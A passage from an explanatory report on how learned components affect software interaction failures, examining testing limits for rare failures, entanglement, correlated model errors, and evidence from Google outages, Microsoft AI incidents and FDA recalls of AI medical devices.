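The share and the overall rate must also cover the same kind of event. If severe incidents involve interactions more often than minor ones, multiplying the share found among severe incidents by a rate that includes every brief slowdown would greatly overstate the number of interaction failures.

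### Why testing cannot establish very low rates

An owner without operating records might try to measure the failure rate by testing, which works for frequent failures but not for very rare ones. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n trials with no failures, the owner can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

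Howard thought Amazon's faulty code could run a million times without failing. Even that result would be consistent with a failure rate of 3 in a million. A program that performs the operation every 10 seconds does so about 3.15 million times a year, so it could still fail about nine times a year.

AECL claimed that the Therac-25's computer would select the wrong energy with a probability of 10⁻¹¹, a figure it could not have tested. Supporting the claim would have required 300 billion treatments without that error. Even if each of the eleven machines had given a generous 10,000 treatments a year, this would have taken 2.7 million years.

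Butler and Finelli set out this limit for safety-critical software in 1993, as did Littlewood and Strigini, who also expressed it as a forecast. If someone initially treats every value of a system's failure rate λ as equally likely, the probability density of λ after t hours without a failure is t·e^(−λt). The chance of surviving another t hours is e^(−λt) for a given λ, and averaging over all values of λ gives exactly 1/2. Under this assumption, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one.

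The loss of Ariane 5 showed that a longer test does not help if its conditions differ from those of actual use. Strictly, the count also starts again whenever someone changes the software or anything it interacts with. Cloud providers update their services constantly, so they rarely gain much experience with one fixed combination.

Redundancy does not remove the limit, because programs that different teams write from the same specification tend to have common-mode failures. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 runs, and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same run only once in 100 million. About 30,000 failure-free runs of each program would support the individual rates. But such programs tend to fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, so the joint rate has to be checked directly, which would take about 300 million failure-free runs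 of the pair.

NASA therefore requires crewed spacecraft to tolerate at least one software error without using their emergency systems, to detect critical software faults and alert the crew, and to let people override the automation.

Long records of use can reveal rarer failures than tests can, because thousands of copies of a system may run for years. Most of the counts below don't include how much the systems were used, so they are better evidence that interaction failures are common among recorded failures than of how often a given system will have one.

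| Source | What the researchers counted | Exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 55 published incidents at Google, Azure and AWS | Unknown | 11 (20%) were cross-system interaction failures; 95% range 12–32% |
| Tang and colleagues | 360 open-source bug reports that named at least two systems | Unknown | 120 (33%) were cross-system interaction failures |
| Tang and colleagues | 105 possible cross-system bugs from an older collection | Unknown | 39 (37%) were cross-system interaction failures |
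| Liu and colleagues, in The Morning Paper | 112 severe Azure incidents due to software bugs | About six months; number of services unknown | 21% from data formats and 13% from timing, or about 8% and 5% of all severe incidents |
| Lutz, in The Morning Paper | 209 safety-related errors in the software of two spacecraft | None, because engineers found them in testing | Interface faults below 48% on Voyager and below 53% on Galileo |
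| Wallace and Kuhn | 2,792 medical device recalls, 1983–91 | Nine years; number of devices in use unknown | 6% related to software |
| Wallace and Kuhn | 342 software faults behind recalls, 1983–97 | Number of devices in use unknown | 2% interface, 3% timing, 43% logic |
| Alemzadeh and colleagues | 5,294 medical device recalls, 2006–11 | Six years; number of devices in use unknown | 14.7% due to software; 22.9% computer-related |
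| Kuhn and colleagues | 329 error reports from a NASA data system | None, because the system was in development | 93% needed one or two conditions |

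## What changes at an interface when one part is learned

The baseline counts describe interfaces between programs that people wrote. A learned component on one side of an interface could change how many interaction failures happen, how long they last or how far they spread. A count of incidents would show only the first of these changes, so longer or more widespread failures could make a system more dangerous while its failure rate stayed the same.

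### No specification to compare with

To identify an interaction failure, one checks whether each part behaved as its specification said. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) points out that developers need machine learning precisely when they cannot express the desired behaviour as program logic. Even a more careful team therefore could not simply write the missing specification. A target score on a set of examples leaves much of the model's behaviour unspecified. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that equally accurate models can disagree about the same person. A language model's answer can also change with the wording of the prompt.

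*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) studies a system that captions photographs using three learned parts. A detector lists words for what is in the image and scores each one. A language model, which does not receive the image, turns the words into 500 possible captions. A reranker then picks the caption that fits the image best. One caption mentioned a blender that was not in the photograph. The detector had listed "blender" with a low score of 0.57, the language model had built an implausible sentence around it, and the reranker had chosen that sentence anyway. All three parts contributed to the mistake, but none clearly broke a requirement.

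Experiments can still show whether such a failure came from one part or from an interaction. Nushi and colleagues paid people to correct one part's output, then ran the rest of the captioning system on the corrected version. If correcting the detector's words produces a good caption, the detector's mistake explains the failure. If the caption improves only when people correct two parts together, the failure came from an interaction. This method works only when people can recognise a correct output. The full set of corrections for 1,000 images cost $1,850.

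The lack of a specification mostly makes failures last longer, because engineers cannot look up which part to repair. It may also cause some failures, since other teams have to guess what a model's output means. Sculley and colleagues complain that predictions often travel between programs as plain numbers, with no information about how to use them. Parts that exchange natural language do not even have a fixed format to check. Conventional software also has the problem of misread outputs, as the mismatched units on the Mars Climate Orbiter showed.

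### Changing anything changes everything

A learned component mixes its inputs, so if someone adds or removes an input, or changes an input's typical values, the model may use all the others differently. Sculley and colleagues call this mixing entanglement, and they call its effect the "Changing Anything Changes Everything" principle. The phrase comes from an earlier paper of theirs, which KDnuggets' *The High Cost of Maintaining Machine Learning Systems* (2015) discusses.

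A small invented model shows how it works. A delivery company wants to predict how many minutes a round will take from the number of parcels, p, and the distance in kilometres, d. The true time is 2p + 3d + 4s, where s is the number of stops, but the model does not receive s. In the company's records, s averages 0.5p + 0.25d. The best linear fit therefore attributes the effect of the stops to the other two inputs:

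2p + 3d + 4(0.5p + 0.25d) = 4p + 4d

The company then adds s as an input and retrains the model, which becomes 2p + 3d + 4s. The weight on parcels has halved and the weight on distance has fallen by a quarter, although nothing about parcels or distance has changed.

For a round with 20 parcels, 8 kilometres and 12 stops, both versions predict 112 minutes, but they respond differently to faulty inputs. If the stop-counting program breaks and reports 0, the new version predicts 64 minutes, while the old one would still have predicted 112. If the parcel count is 10 too high, the old version is wrong by 40 minutes and the new one by 20. Anyone who had tested how the model handles a bad parcel count would have to repeat the test once the stop count was added, even though parcels are still counted the same way.

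Sculley and colleagues describe how this can cause a failure. A company changes its product numbering and gives its model both the old and the new numbers during the transition. Afterward, the model still depends on the old numbers for some products. When someone deletes the code that supplies them, the model's predictions go wrong. The deletion worked as intended, and the model had worked well on the data it received, so this is an interaction failure.

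In conventional code, compilers and linkers can list what depends on a function before anyone deletes it. Sculley and colleagues found that tools for tracing data in this way were far less common. Other teams may also read a model's predictions from a log without telling its owner, who then cannot know whom an update will affect. Entanglement probably raises the number of failures per change, and this unannounced use of predictions lets failures spread further. The paper draws on experience at Google and does not count failures, so it does not show how large either effect is. Sculley and colleagues suggest some remedies, such as giving each model a frozen copy of an input until someone has checked the new version, though the copy can go out of date.

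### Better parts, worse systems

A learned part can adapt to the mistakes of the part before it, so correcting those mistakes can make the output worse. In the captioning system, people judged 57.8% of the original captions satisfactory. When Nushi and colleagues had people correct the detector's list of activities, the share fell to 57.1%. The language model often could not make a sensible sentence from the correct words and produced captions such as "A woman holding an office".

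That drop is seven images in 1,000, which could be chance, and most corrections helped. Correcting all of the detector's output added 10.2 percentage points, correcting the language model's added 1.5, and correcting the reranker's added 15.8. These gains sum to 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 gained by making all the corrections together. The two totals would not be this close if interactions dominated the system's errors.

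Retraining the later parts does not always solve the problem. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, tested a system of the kind a self-driving car might use. One model estimates disparity, the shift in an object's position between the images from two cameras, which indicates its distance. Other models use this estimate to detect cars and pedestrians. When they installed a better disparity model, with an average error of 1.21 instead of 1.28, and retrained the detectors, the main score for car detection fell from 39.91 to 38.75 (higher is better). The score also fell with a second type of detector.

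The new disparity model was more accurate within 20 metres but less accurate further away, where most of the cars were. The score for one pedestrian detector fell from 34.42 to 27.64, even though the test covered only pedestrians within 20 metres. That detector had also been trained on distant pedestrians, whose shapes were now noisier. When it was trained only on nearby pedestrians, switching to the new disparity model raised its score from 30.53 to 34.20. The experiment shows that such failures can happen in a realistic system, but not how common they are.

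Improving one model can also make the combined result worse when several models vote. Suppose three models answer six yes-or-no questions. Model A is wrong on questions 1 and 2, B on 3 and 4, and C on 5 and 6, so the majority is right every time. A's owner then replaces it with a better model that is wrong only on question 3. B is also wrong on that question, so the majority answer is now wrong.

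Updating a model can break individual answers even when average accuracy improves. Researchers call an answer that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) defines the negative flip rate as the probability that the new model is wrong, given that the old one was right. If the old model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and the new one answers 850, the update may have corrected 90 answers and broken 40. Accuracy would then rise by five percentage points, with a negative flip rate of 40/800, or 5%. Any program that relied on those 40 answers would now receive wrong ones. According to the paper, no single signal predicts which answers an update will break.

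Developers can reduce negative flips by training the new model to imitate the old one, by combining several models, or by choosing between the old and new predictions case by case, according to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026). *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) presents a way to protect a classifier's old categories when developers add new ones, but warns that the classifier may then learn the new categories less well.

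Updates to conventional software also break things that used to work. In 2005, Knight Capital disabled Power Peg's stopping mechanism by moving a counter. But a programmer who edits one routine usually doesn't change the instructions in others, whereas retraining a model can change any of its answers. This raises the number of failures, especially for models that owners update often.

### Wrong answers instead of crashes

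Most of the open-source interaction failures that Tang and colleagues studied stopped a program or a job, which somebody would soon notice. A learned component usually produces an output even when something around it has gone wrong.

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's language model Claude complained that its answers were getting worse. The decline looked like normal variation at first, but three separate infrastructure bugs had caused it, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses more often than it should have. Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice the problems. On 12 September,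 more than a month after the decline began, it announced on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that engineers had found the causes and put mitigations in place. AWS's engineers, by comparison, took 50 minutes to trace the fault that had made their database unreachable.

The bugs were in the infrastructure that ran Claude, so they may have been ordinary component failures. The learned component changed how they appeared to users. A request that reached the wrong server could still get a fluent answer, but of lower quality.

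Suppose a routing fault affects 5% of requests and lowers accuracy on those from 90% to 50%. Overall accuracy then falls from 90% to 88%. If the owner grades 900 answers, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(0.9 × 0.1/900), or 1 percentage point, so the fall is only twice the size of ordinary chance variation. If the fault caused a crash instead, a single crash report would reveal it.

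Silent errors therefore mainly make failures last longer. They can also make failures spread further, because the next program accepts a plausible wrong answer but would have stopped at an error message. A few of the conventional software failures in Tang and colleagues' sample also produced wrong results without a crash.

### One model in many places

Ariane 5's backup unit failed along with the active one because both ran the same program, and many products that share a model can fail together for the same reason. Using different models helps less than one might expect, because separately trained models make many of the same mistakes.

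Programs written separately by different people can also fail on the same inputs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at two universities each write a program for the same anti-missile task without consulting each other. In a million tests, 23 of the programs were right more than 99.9% of the time. But programs failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and some tests caused eight programs to fail.

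Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. Of the 48 programs that passed an entry test, 27 never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many made the same geometry error of calculating the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The two circles differ when the points form an obtuse triangle. Although AI wrote the programs, they were conventional software. The experiment does not show that AI systems share mistakes more than the students did.

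Studies of the models' own answers also find a lot of agreement. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. If that continues, choosing the best model from each of several suppliers will give less protection as models improve.

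*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a question incorrectly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models and compares it with 0.1 to 0.3 for people. The 0.77 figure probably overstates the models' dependence on each other. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception.

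Hard questions complicate all of these measurements. Suppose half the questions are easy and nobody gets them wrong, while two models each get 40% of the hard ones wrong. Each model is then wrong on 20% of all questions, so multiplying their overall error rates predicts that both will be wrong on 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. But even if the models err independently on each hard question, both will be wrong on half of 0.4 × 0.4, or 8%. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, allowed for difficulty and found that much of the apparent correlation disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative. They also found that when all the models under study are alike, the method wrongly attributes their shared errors to hard questions, and they could not determine whether difficulty or similarity between the models was the right explanation.

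Someone who uses a second model as a backup has to plan for the 8% whatever its cause. The cause does matter for estimating how much learned components add, because questions that are hard for every model may also be hard for people and programs, and then part of the correlation would have existed without any learned component.

Shared errors mainly make a failure spread further. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job description. If every employer ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of them were presumably poor candidates whom any sensible employer would reject, so not all of the gap is due to error.

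Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that using one algorithm everywhere makes such exclusion more likely. They argue that a single system combining many algorithms can do at least as well as those algorithms used separately. The size of the gain depends on how much the combined algorithms differ. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, selected groups of five from 38 models for differences in how they construct their answers. Under majority vote, these groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other equally capable groups.

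### Interfaces that a learned part makes safer

Many interaction failures happen because a program rejects data in an unexpected form, as Spark did when HDFS gave a file's size as −1. A language model in Spark's place might well have inferred that −1 meant the size was unknown. Mismatched data was the largest category in Tang and colleagues' sample, so a component that tolerates unexpected data could help with many failures. They did not test one, so the proportion it would prevent is unknown.

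Tolerance also makes the remaining errors harder to notice. Suppose 20 of 1,000 messages are malformed (the numbers are invented). A rigid parser, which accepts only a fixed format, rejects all 20, and 20 jobs fail. A learned reader interprets 18 correctly and two wrongly. That is 90% fewer failures, but the two that remain are silent, meaning nothing reports them. If a silent error does more than ten times as much harm as a failed job, the rigid parser is still the better choice. The learned reader might also misread some of the other 980 messages, and a 1% error rate would add about ten mistakes. Using the parser first and passing only the rejected messages to the learned reader would be safer.

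Learned components can also replace large sets of hand-written rules. With 200 rules there are 19,900 pairs that might conflict, and the people who wrote the rules may never have compared most of those pairs. In the delivery model, a programmer who kept the formula 4p + 4d and added 4s would count the effect of the stops twice and predict 160 minutes instead of 112. Retraining avoids this because it adjusts all the weights together, so entanglement prevents one kind of interaction failure while causing others. But retraining can resolve only conflicts that appear in the training data. Replacing rules with a model also creates new interfaces. Sculley and colleagues estimate that a mature system might be at most 5% machine learning code and at least 95% "glue code", which moves data into and out of general-purpose packages.

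The evidence is better for another benefit of AI systems: they make it cheap to write several versions of a conventional program and use the majority output. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, single programs failed an average of 387 of the million tests, and groups of three failed 131. Much of the gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. The 95th percentile barely changed, falling from 429 failures to 419, because voting cannot remove an error that two of the three programs share.

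Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a smaller improvement across 224 programming problems. Voting among five versions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which reduced the share of incorrect solutions by about a quarter. That was 44% of the gain possible if the versions had failed independently, and the figure fell below 30% when one model wrote all five.

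### Does anyone understand a large conventional system?

A learned component may not make matters much worse if nobody can fully understand a large conventional system either. This objection has good support. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concludes that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability of ordinary life-critical software. Tang and colleagues tested Spark and Hive together and found previously unknown mismatches, even though both programs are widely used. Sculley and colleagues illustrate the dangers of obsolete code in learned systems with Knight Capital, whose losses came from conventional software.

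The objection is strongest when it concerns predicting accidents. Nobody foresaw the Amazon outage, even though the people who ran the system could inspect its code. A learned component would not have made that race condition any harder to foresee.

Failures that come from a learned component itself are likely to take longer to repair than failures in conventional code, even if both kinds of system surprise their owners equally often. AECL corrected the Therac-25's counter by storing a fixed value in it, and AWS validated a fix for its race condition within two days. In both cases, engineers could find the instructions that caused the failure and change them without rewriting the rest. A trained model rarely contains a single instruction that causes a wrong answer, and retraining it to correct that answer may make other answers wrong.

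The difference has exceptions in both directions. The official investigation into the sudden swing in US government bond prices on 15 October 2014 found no single clear cause, while Anthropic identified all three of its bugs, which were in the infrastructure around the model. A model can also be easier to test than a race condition, because an unchanged model with its random choices switched off will normally give the same wrong answer to the same input. Its owner can often restore the previous version and its old answers, provided no other part has since adapted to the new ones.

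## Outage and recall records with and without learned components

To measure directly how many failures a learned component adds, a company would have to run the same service with a learned component and with a conventional one over the same period, and count the failures of each. Companies have little reason to do this, so the next best evidence is the records they keep anyway, such as outage reviews, incident tickets and product recalls. These allow some comparison between systems with and without learned components, although the systems usually differ in other ways too.

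### Nearly 15 years of outages at Google

A machine learning pipeline collects and prepares data, trains a model on them and delivers each new version to the programs that use it. In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) drew on almost 15 years of experience to examine outages in one of Google's largest and oldest pipelines. They sorted the outages by whether the cause was specific to machine learning and whether it came from the system being distributed across many machines. Most outages were not specific to machine learning and had more to do with the distributed system.

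*Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* (Huyen, 2022) reports that 60 of 96 failures (62.5%) had causes not directly related to machine learning, with a 95% range of about 53% to 72% for a sample of this size. Typical causes were scheduler errors and incorrect joins of data from several sources. *Demystifying ML in Production* (McGlohon, 2021) describes the same outages as 30% "inherent to ML" and 40% "inherent to distributed systems". The 30% is lower than the 37.5% that Huyen's count leaves for machine learning, probably because "inherent" was a stricter test than "directly related".

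These are outages of every kind, and neither account gives a separate count of interaction failures, though McGlohon lists error-prone interactions between systems as a usual cause, alongside overload and poorly checked updates. Failures specific to machine learning can also be interaction failures. In one of Huyen's examples, engineers do not correctly copy a change in the training pipeline to the pipeline that runs the finished model. Each pipeline may work as coded, but the model receives inputs prepared differently from its training data.

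All the outages came from one system at one company, which removes many possible differences between them. But there was no version of the pipeline without a model, so we can't tell how many of the 60 ordinary failures a conventional system would have had. Some may have happened only because the model needed so much data from so many sources. The "glue code" that Sculley and colleagues describe is also conventional software, but much of it exists only to serve a model.

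Outage records also miss gradual declines in a model's accuracy. Huyen describes a company that bought a model to predict how much of each grocery item it would need the following week. The model worked well at first, but a year later it was overestimating demand for some items, which expired on the shelves, and underestimating it for others. Staff corrected its output by hand until the predictions became too poor to use. The software kept running throughout, so an outage log would probably not have recorded the problem.

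### Incidents at Microsoft

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) included a comparison group, which the Google study lacked. The researchers searched Microsoft's incident database from June 2020, after the release of the language model GPT-3, to February 2024. They selected incidents that belonged to a generative AI service, such as the one through which customers use GPT models, or whose titles contained a word such as "GPT" or "LLM". They found hundreds of thousands, and collected the same number from Microsoft's other cloud services over the same period.

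Both groups came from the same company, period and database, but the services differed in their tasks, hardware and age. Because the groups were the same size, the comparison can't show which kind of service fails more often. Microsoft's policy was to publish only normalised numbers, so the absolute counts are unknown. Incidents at the AI services rose nearly tenfold between the GPT-3.5 period and the release of GPT-4, but millions of people were starting to use these services, and the study has no figures for how much they were used.

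To find causes, two researchers read a smaller set of severe incidents and assigned each to its main category.

| Main cause | Share of severe AI incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 27.2% | Faulty graphics processors produced gibberish |
| Configuration | 24.5% | Engineers set up far too few copies of a model during maintenance |
| Code | 21.5% | An upload program accepted a malformed dataset and passed it on |
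| External usage | 14.1% | A customer's badly formed queries overloaded a processor |
| Operation error | 12.7% | Staff used expired credentials |

Operators of any cloud service would recognize most of these causes. They would also recognize most of the symptoms, since 49.8% of the incidents made a service slow or partly unavailable and 35.7% were failed deployments. In the remaining 14.5%, the service returned an invalid result without reporting an error. This group includes poor answers (10.7%) and content filters that let harmful text through or blocked acceptable text (3.8%). Invalid results can also come from outside the model, as with the faulty processors.

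Cross-system bugs, which engineers could fix only by changing several services, caused 6.3% of the severe incidents. This is the study's closest category to interaction failures, which it did not set out to count. Another 6.4% came from configuration updates, some of which made one component incompatible with another, and 6.7% came from code that failed to check data before passing it to the model. The three categories total 19.4%, so interaction failures may account for between 6% and 19% of the severe incidents.

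That range includes the 8% to 14% found among severe Azure incidents in 2018, but the two studies used different definitions. A much better test would have been possible if Chen and colleagues had published the causes of incidents in their comparison group.

### Slower detection and repair

The comparison group is more useful for studying what happened after a failure began. People, such as customers and engineers, reported 38.3% of the AI incidents and 13.7% of the others, and automatic monitors found the rest. The monitors for AI services also raised more false alarms (11.0% compared with 3.8%).

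Invalid answers explain part of the difference in detection. Underwood (2021) told a conference of reliability engineers that model quality is hard to monitor, so many incidents are "detected first in public". If people had to find every incident with an invalid result (14.5% of the total), and found 13.7% of the others, as they do at conventional services, they would have reported 14.5% + 0.137 × 85.5%, or about 26% of AI incidents. That accounts for only half of the gap between 13.7% and 38.3%. The calculation is rough because the 14.5% comes from severe incidents alone, but people must also have been finding many failures of a kind that monitors normally catch.

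One reason may be that Microsoft had less varied monitoring for its AI services. It had 25.9 different monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors reported in those services, compared with 74.4 for its other services. Chen and colleagues add that many of the AI monitors were adapted from tools for conventional services.

The AI incidents also took longer to mitigate, averaging 1.12 time units compared with 0.65 for conventional incidents. The ratio is 1.72, although the paper also gives it as 1.83. Part of the delay came from reports that were late or less informative than automatic alerts, which often linked to repair instructions. But AI incidents still took longer than conventional ones of the same severity or with the same kind of detection. Engineers used improvised fixes, which were usually quick, to solve 54.7% of the conventional incidents but only 22.4% of the AI incidents.

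Murphy and Underwood (2025), in *Unsolved Problems in MLOps*, give reasons to expect this from learned components. An engineer can check a database by sending it a trivial request with a known answer. To test a language model in a similar way, the engineer might ask how many legs humans have and check that the answer is "two". If a new version correctly adds that some people have one leg or none, the test may report a fault. Learned components are also harder to repair, because retraining a large model can take months and cost millions of dollars, while building a new version of a conventional program is routine. Murphy and Underwood also cite a 2024 survey in which half of the machine learning practitioners did not monitor their model's performance in use.

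McGlohon concluded in 2021 that machine learning systems are "weird, but no more than other systems we deal with". Her view fits the evidence on causes, since most outages at Google and most severe incidents at Microsoft began with ordinary faults. Murphy and Underwood's view (Underwood also worked on the Google study) is compatible with hers and fits the evidence on detection and repair, because an AI service can fail for ordinary reasons and still be harder to monitor and fix.

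### Why manufacturers recall AI medical devices

Medical devices allow a comparison across many companies. Most reach the American market through 510(k) clearance, in which a manufacturer shows the FDA, usually without a clinical trial, that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA publishes a list of authorised devices that use AI, which researchers can match against its recall records. A recall can mean correcting a device or removing it from the market.

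Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) compared the causes manufacturers gave for recalls in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*. Manufacturers cited software as the cause of 9% of 43,100 recalls of 510(k) devices without AI, 39% of 9,639 recalls in a software-related group, and 46% of 162 recalls of AI devices.

The comparison between 39% and 46% seems the most relevant, but the researchers built the software group by searching for the word "software" in device names and recall records, including the recorded cause. The search captured all 3,715 recalls that software had caused, but it could miss a software-driven device recalled for a broken part if the record did not mention software. The true share for software-driven devices is therefore probably below 39%.

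The AI devices also had less hardware that could break. Of the 903 AI devices that Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, 664 were standalone software. We would expect software to cause a larger share of recalls among devices with less hardware, even if it were no less reliable than other software.

Manufacturers were still investigating the cause of 37 of the 162 AI recalls (23%), compared with 6% in the software group. Depending on the results, software's share of the AI recalls could be from 46% to 69%. The investigations might be unfinished because faults in AI devices are hard to diagnose, or only because the recalls were recent.

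The recorded causes include no category for interaction failures. The nearest is "software in the use environment", which accounts for 93 of the 3,715 recalls that software caused, or 2.5%. No AI recall had this cause, but if the true share were also 2.5%, we would expect only about two among the 75 AI recalls that software caused, with a 15% chance of finding none. Chen, Teng and colleagues also highlight recalls caused by changes to a product or process, which made up 7% of AI recalls and 5% of those in the software group, a difference of about three recalls.

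### Are AI devices recalled sooner?

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that manufacturers had recalled 60 of 950 AI devices (6.3%) by November 2024. Those 60 devices had 182 recall events, counting a recall that covered several devices once for each. Of these events, 79 (43.4%) happened within a year of clearance, which Lee and colleagues describe as about double the rate for all 510(k) devices.

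That comparison depends heavily on how long researchers followed the devices. If recalls came at a constant pace, half of them would fall in the first year of a two-year follow-up, but only a tenth in the first year of a ten-year one. Lee and colleagues took their comparison from *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021), which followed devices for two to 12 years. Many AI devices reached the market too recently to be followed that long. Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices Cleared Through the FDA 510(k) Pathway*, warn about the same effect in their data, where the most recently cleared devices have fewer recalls, perhaps only because there has been less time to find faults.

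A fairer comparison uses the share of devices first recalled within a given time after clearance. Dubin and colleagues found that this share was 12.6% after nine years for 510(k) devices. If the rate is constant, about 1.5% of the devices not yet recalled have a first recall each year. Medical specialty matters too, because about three-quarters of AI devices are for radiology. In Dubin and colleagues' data, manufacturers recalled 16.1% of 510(k) radiology devices and 10.7% of all 510(k) devices, so the expected rate for radiology is about 1.5 times the average.

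| Time since clearance | AI devices with a recall (Lee and colleagues) | Expected for all 510(k) devices | Expected for radiology devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.4% | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| 3 years | 6.5% | 4.4% | 6.5% |
| 5 years | 8.2% | 7.2% | 10.6% |

By this estimate, AI devices had more recalls than expected in the first year, but after three years they were level with radiology devices in general. Even the first-year difference is uncertain, because the observed 3.4% has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points and is only about two standard errors above the expected 2.2%. The estimate also assumes a constant recall rate. If conventional devices also have more recalls soon after clearance, the expected first-year figures are too low and the real gap is smaller.

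Publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the AI devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press these companies to launch products quickly. Another possible explanation is that their devices are more widely used, which makes faults more likely to be noticed. Devices without reported clinical validation also had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for company type, specialty and year of clearance. Inadequate testing may therefore explain some recalls that one would attribute to AI in a simple comparison.

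Lee and colleagues attribute 109 of the 182 events to diagnostic or measurement errors. A wrong measurement could come from a model, a sensor or a mismatch between the two, so this category doesn't distinguish interaction failures from other failures. The data also leave out software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls.

### Hardware, users and connections

Ren and colleagues found recalls for 43 of 903 AI devices (4.8%), after a median of 458 days. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of the standalone software. The researchers modelled the time from authorisation to recall, which allows for the shorter records of newer devices. After adjusting for other factors, they found that the combined devices were about 4.5 times as likely to be recalled at any given time (95% range 1.9 to 10.7).

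If learned components caused most of the recalls, we might expect more recalls of standalone software, where the model is a larger part of the product. In products that combine hardware and software, the hardware could have failed by itself, or connecting it to the software could have made new interaction failures possible. Standalone software may also be easier to correct with an ordinary update, which never enters the recall records.

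Ren and colleagues also examined problem reports, some of which describe trouble between a device and its surroundings. Manufacturers recalled 12 of the 31 devices with reported use problems, where people didn't use a device as its manufacturer expected. They also recalled five of the ten devices with reported communication problems and three of the eight with reported compatibility problems. These shares are far above the overall recall rate of 4.8%, but a problem report doesn't establish why a device was recalled, and widely used devices probably attract more reports of every kind.

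The paper presents use problems as a safety challenge unique to AI systems, but it has no comparison group of conventional devices, so it cannot show that they are unique. The Therac-25's operators also surprised its designers when they corrected entries quickly and continued after error messages.

The table lists what each comparison held constant.

| Source | Groups compared | Held constant | Not held constant | Failures counted |
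|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papasian and Underwood | Machine learning and other causes in one pipeline | Company and system | No version without a model | Outages of every kind |
| Chen, Yan and colleagues | Generative AI and other cloud services | Company, period, database, number of incidents | Task, hardware, age, growth | Incidents of every kind; 6.3% were cross-system bugs |
| Chen, Teng and colleagues | AI, software-related and all other 510(k) devices | Regulator, clearance route, list of causes | Type of device, age, amount of hardware | Recalls of every kind |
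| Lee and colleagues | AI devices and a published figure for 510(k) devices | Regulator and, for nearly all devices, clearance route | Length of follow-up, specialty | Recalls of every kind |
| Ren and colleagues | Different kinds of AI device | Regulator; a statistical model allowed for time and specialty | No conventional devices | Recalls of every kind |

### Learned or merely new?

Products with learned components tend to be new. New products of any kind may have undiscovered faults, incomplete monitoring and staff who are still learning to repair them. A comparison between new AI systems and older conventional ones therefore combines the effect of the learned components with the effect of age.

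At Microsoft, 45.9% of the generative AI services were still in development or preview. We can calculate whether this could explain the whole difference in detection. Suppose people reported 13.7% of incidents at the mature AI services, the same share as at conventional ones, and incidents were spread evenly across services. To reach the overall 38.3%, people would have had to report about 67% of incidents at the early-stage services:

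(38.3 − 0.541 × 13.7) / 0.459 ≈ 67

That share is high but possible for services with few monitors. The difference could therefore come from age alone, learned components alone, or both. Rapid growth and scarce specialised hardware could also have contributed, and neither is a property of learning.

The medical data fit the age explanation somewhat better. In Lee and colleagues' figures, 3.4% of AI devices were first recalled within a year of clearance, compared with about 0.9% a year between the third and fifth years. The rate would fall like this if manufacturers found most faults early, but it could also fall if older AI devices were simpler than recent ones, since only older devices have five years of records.

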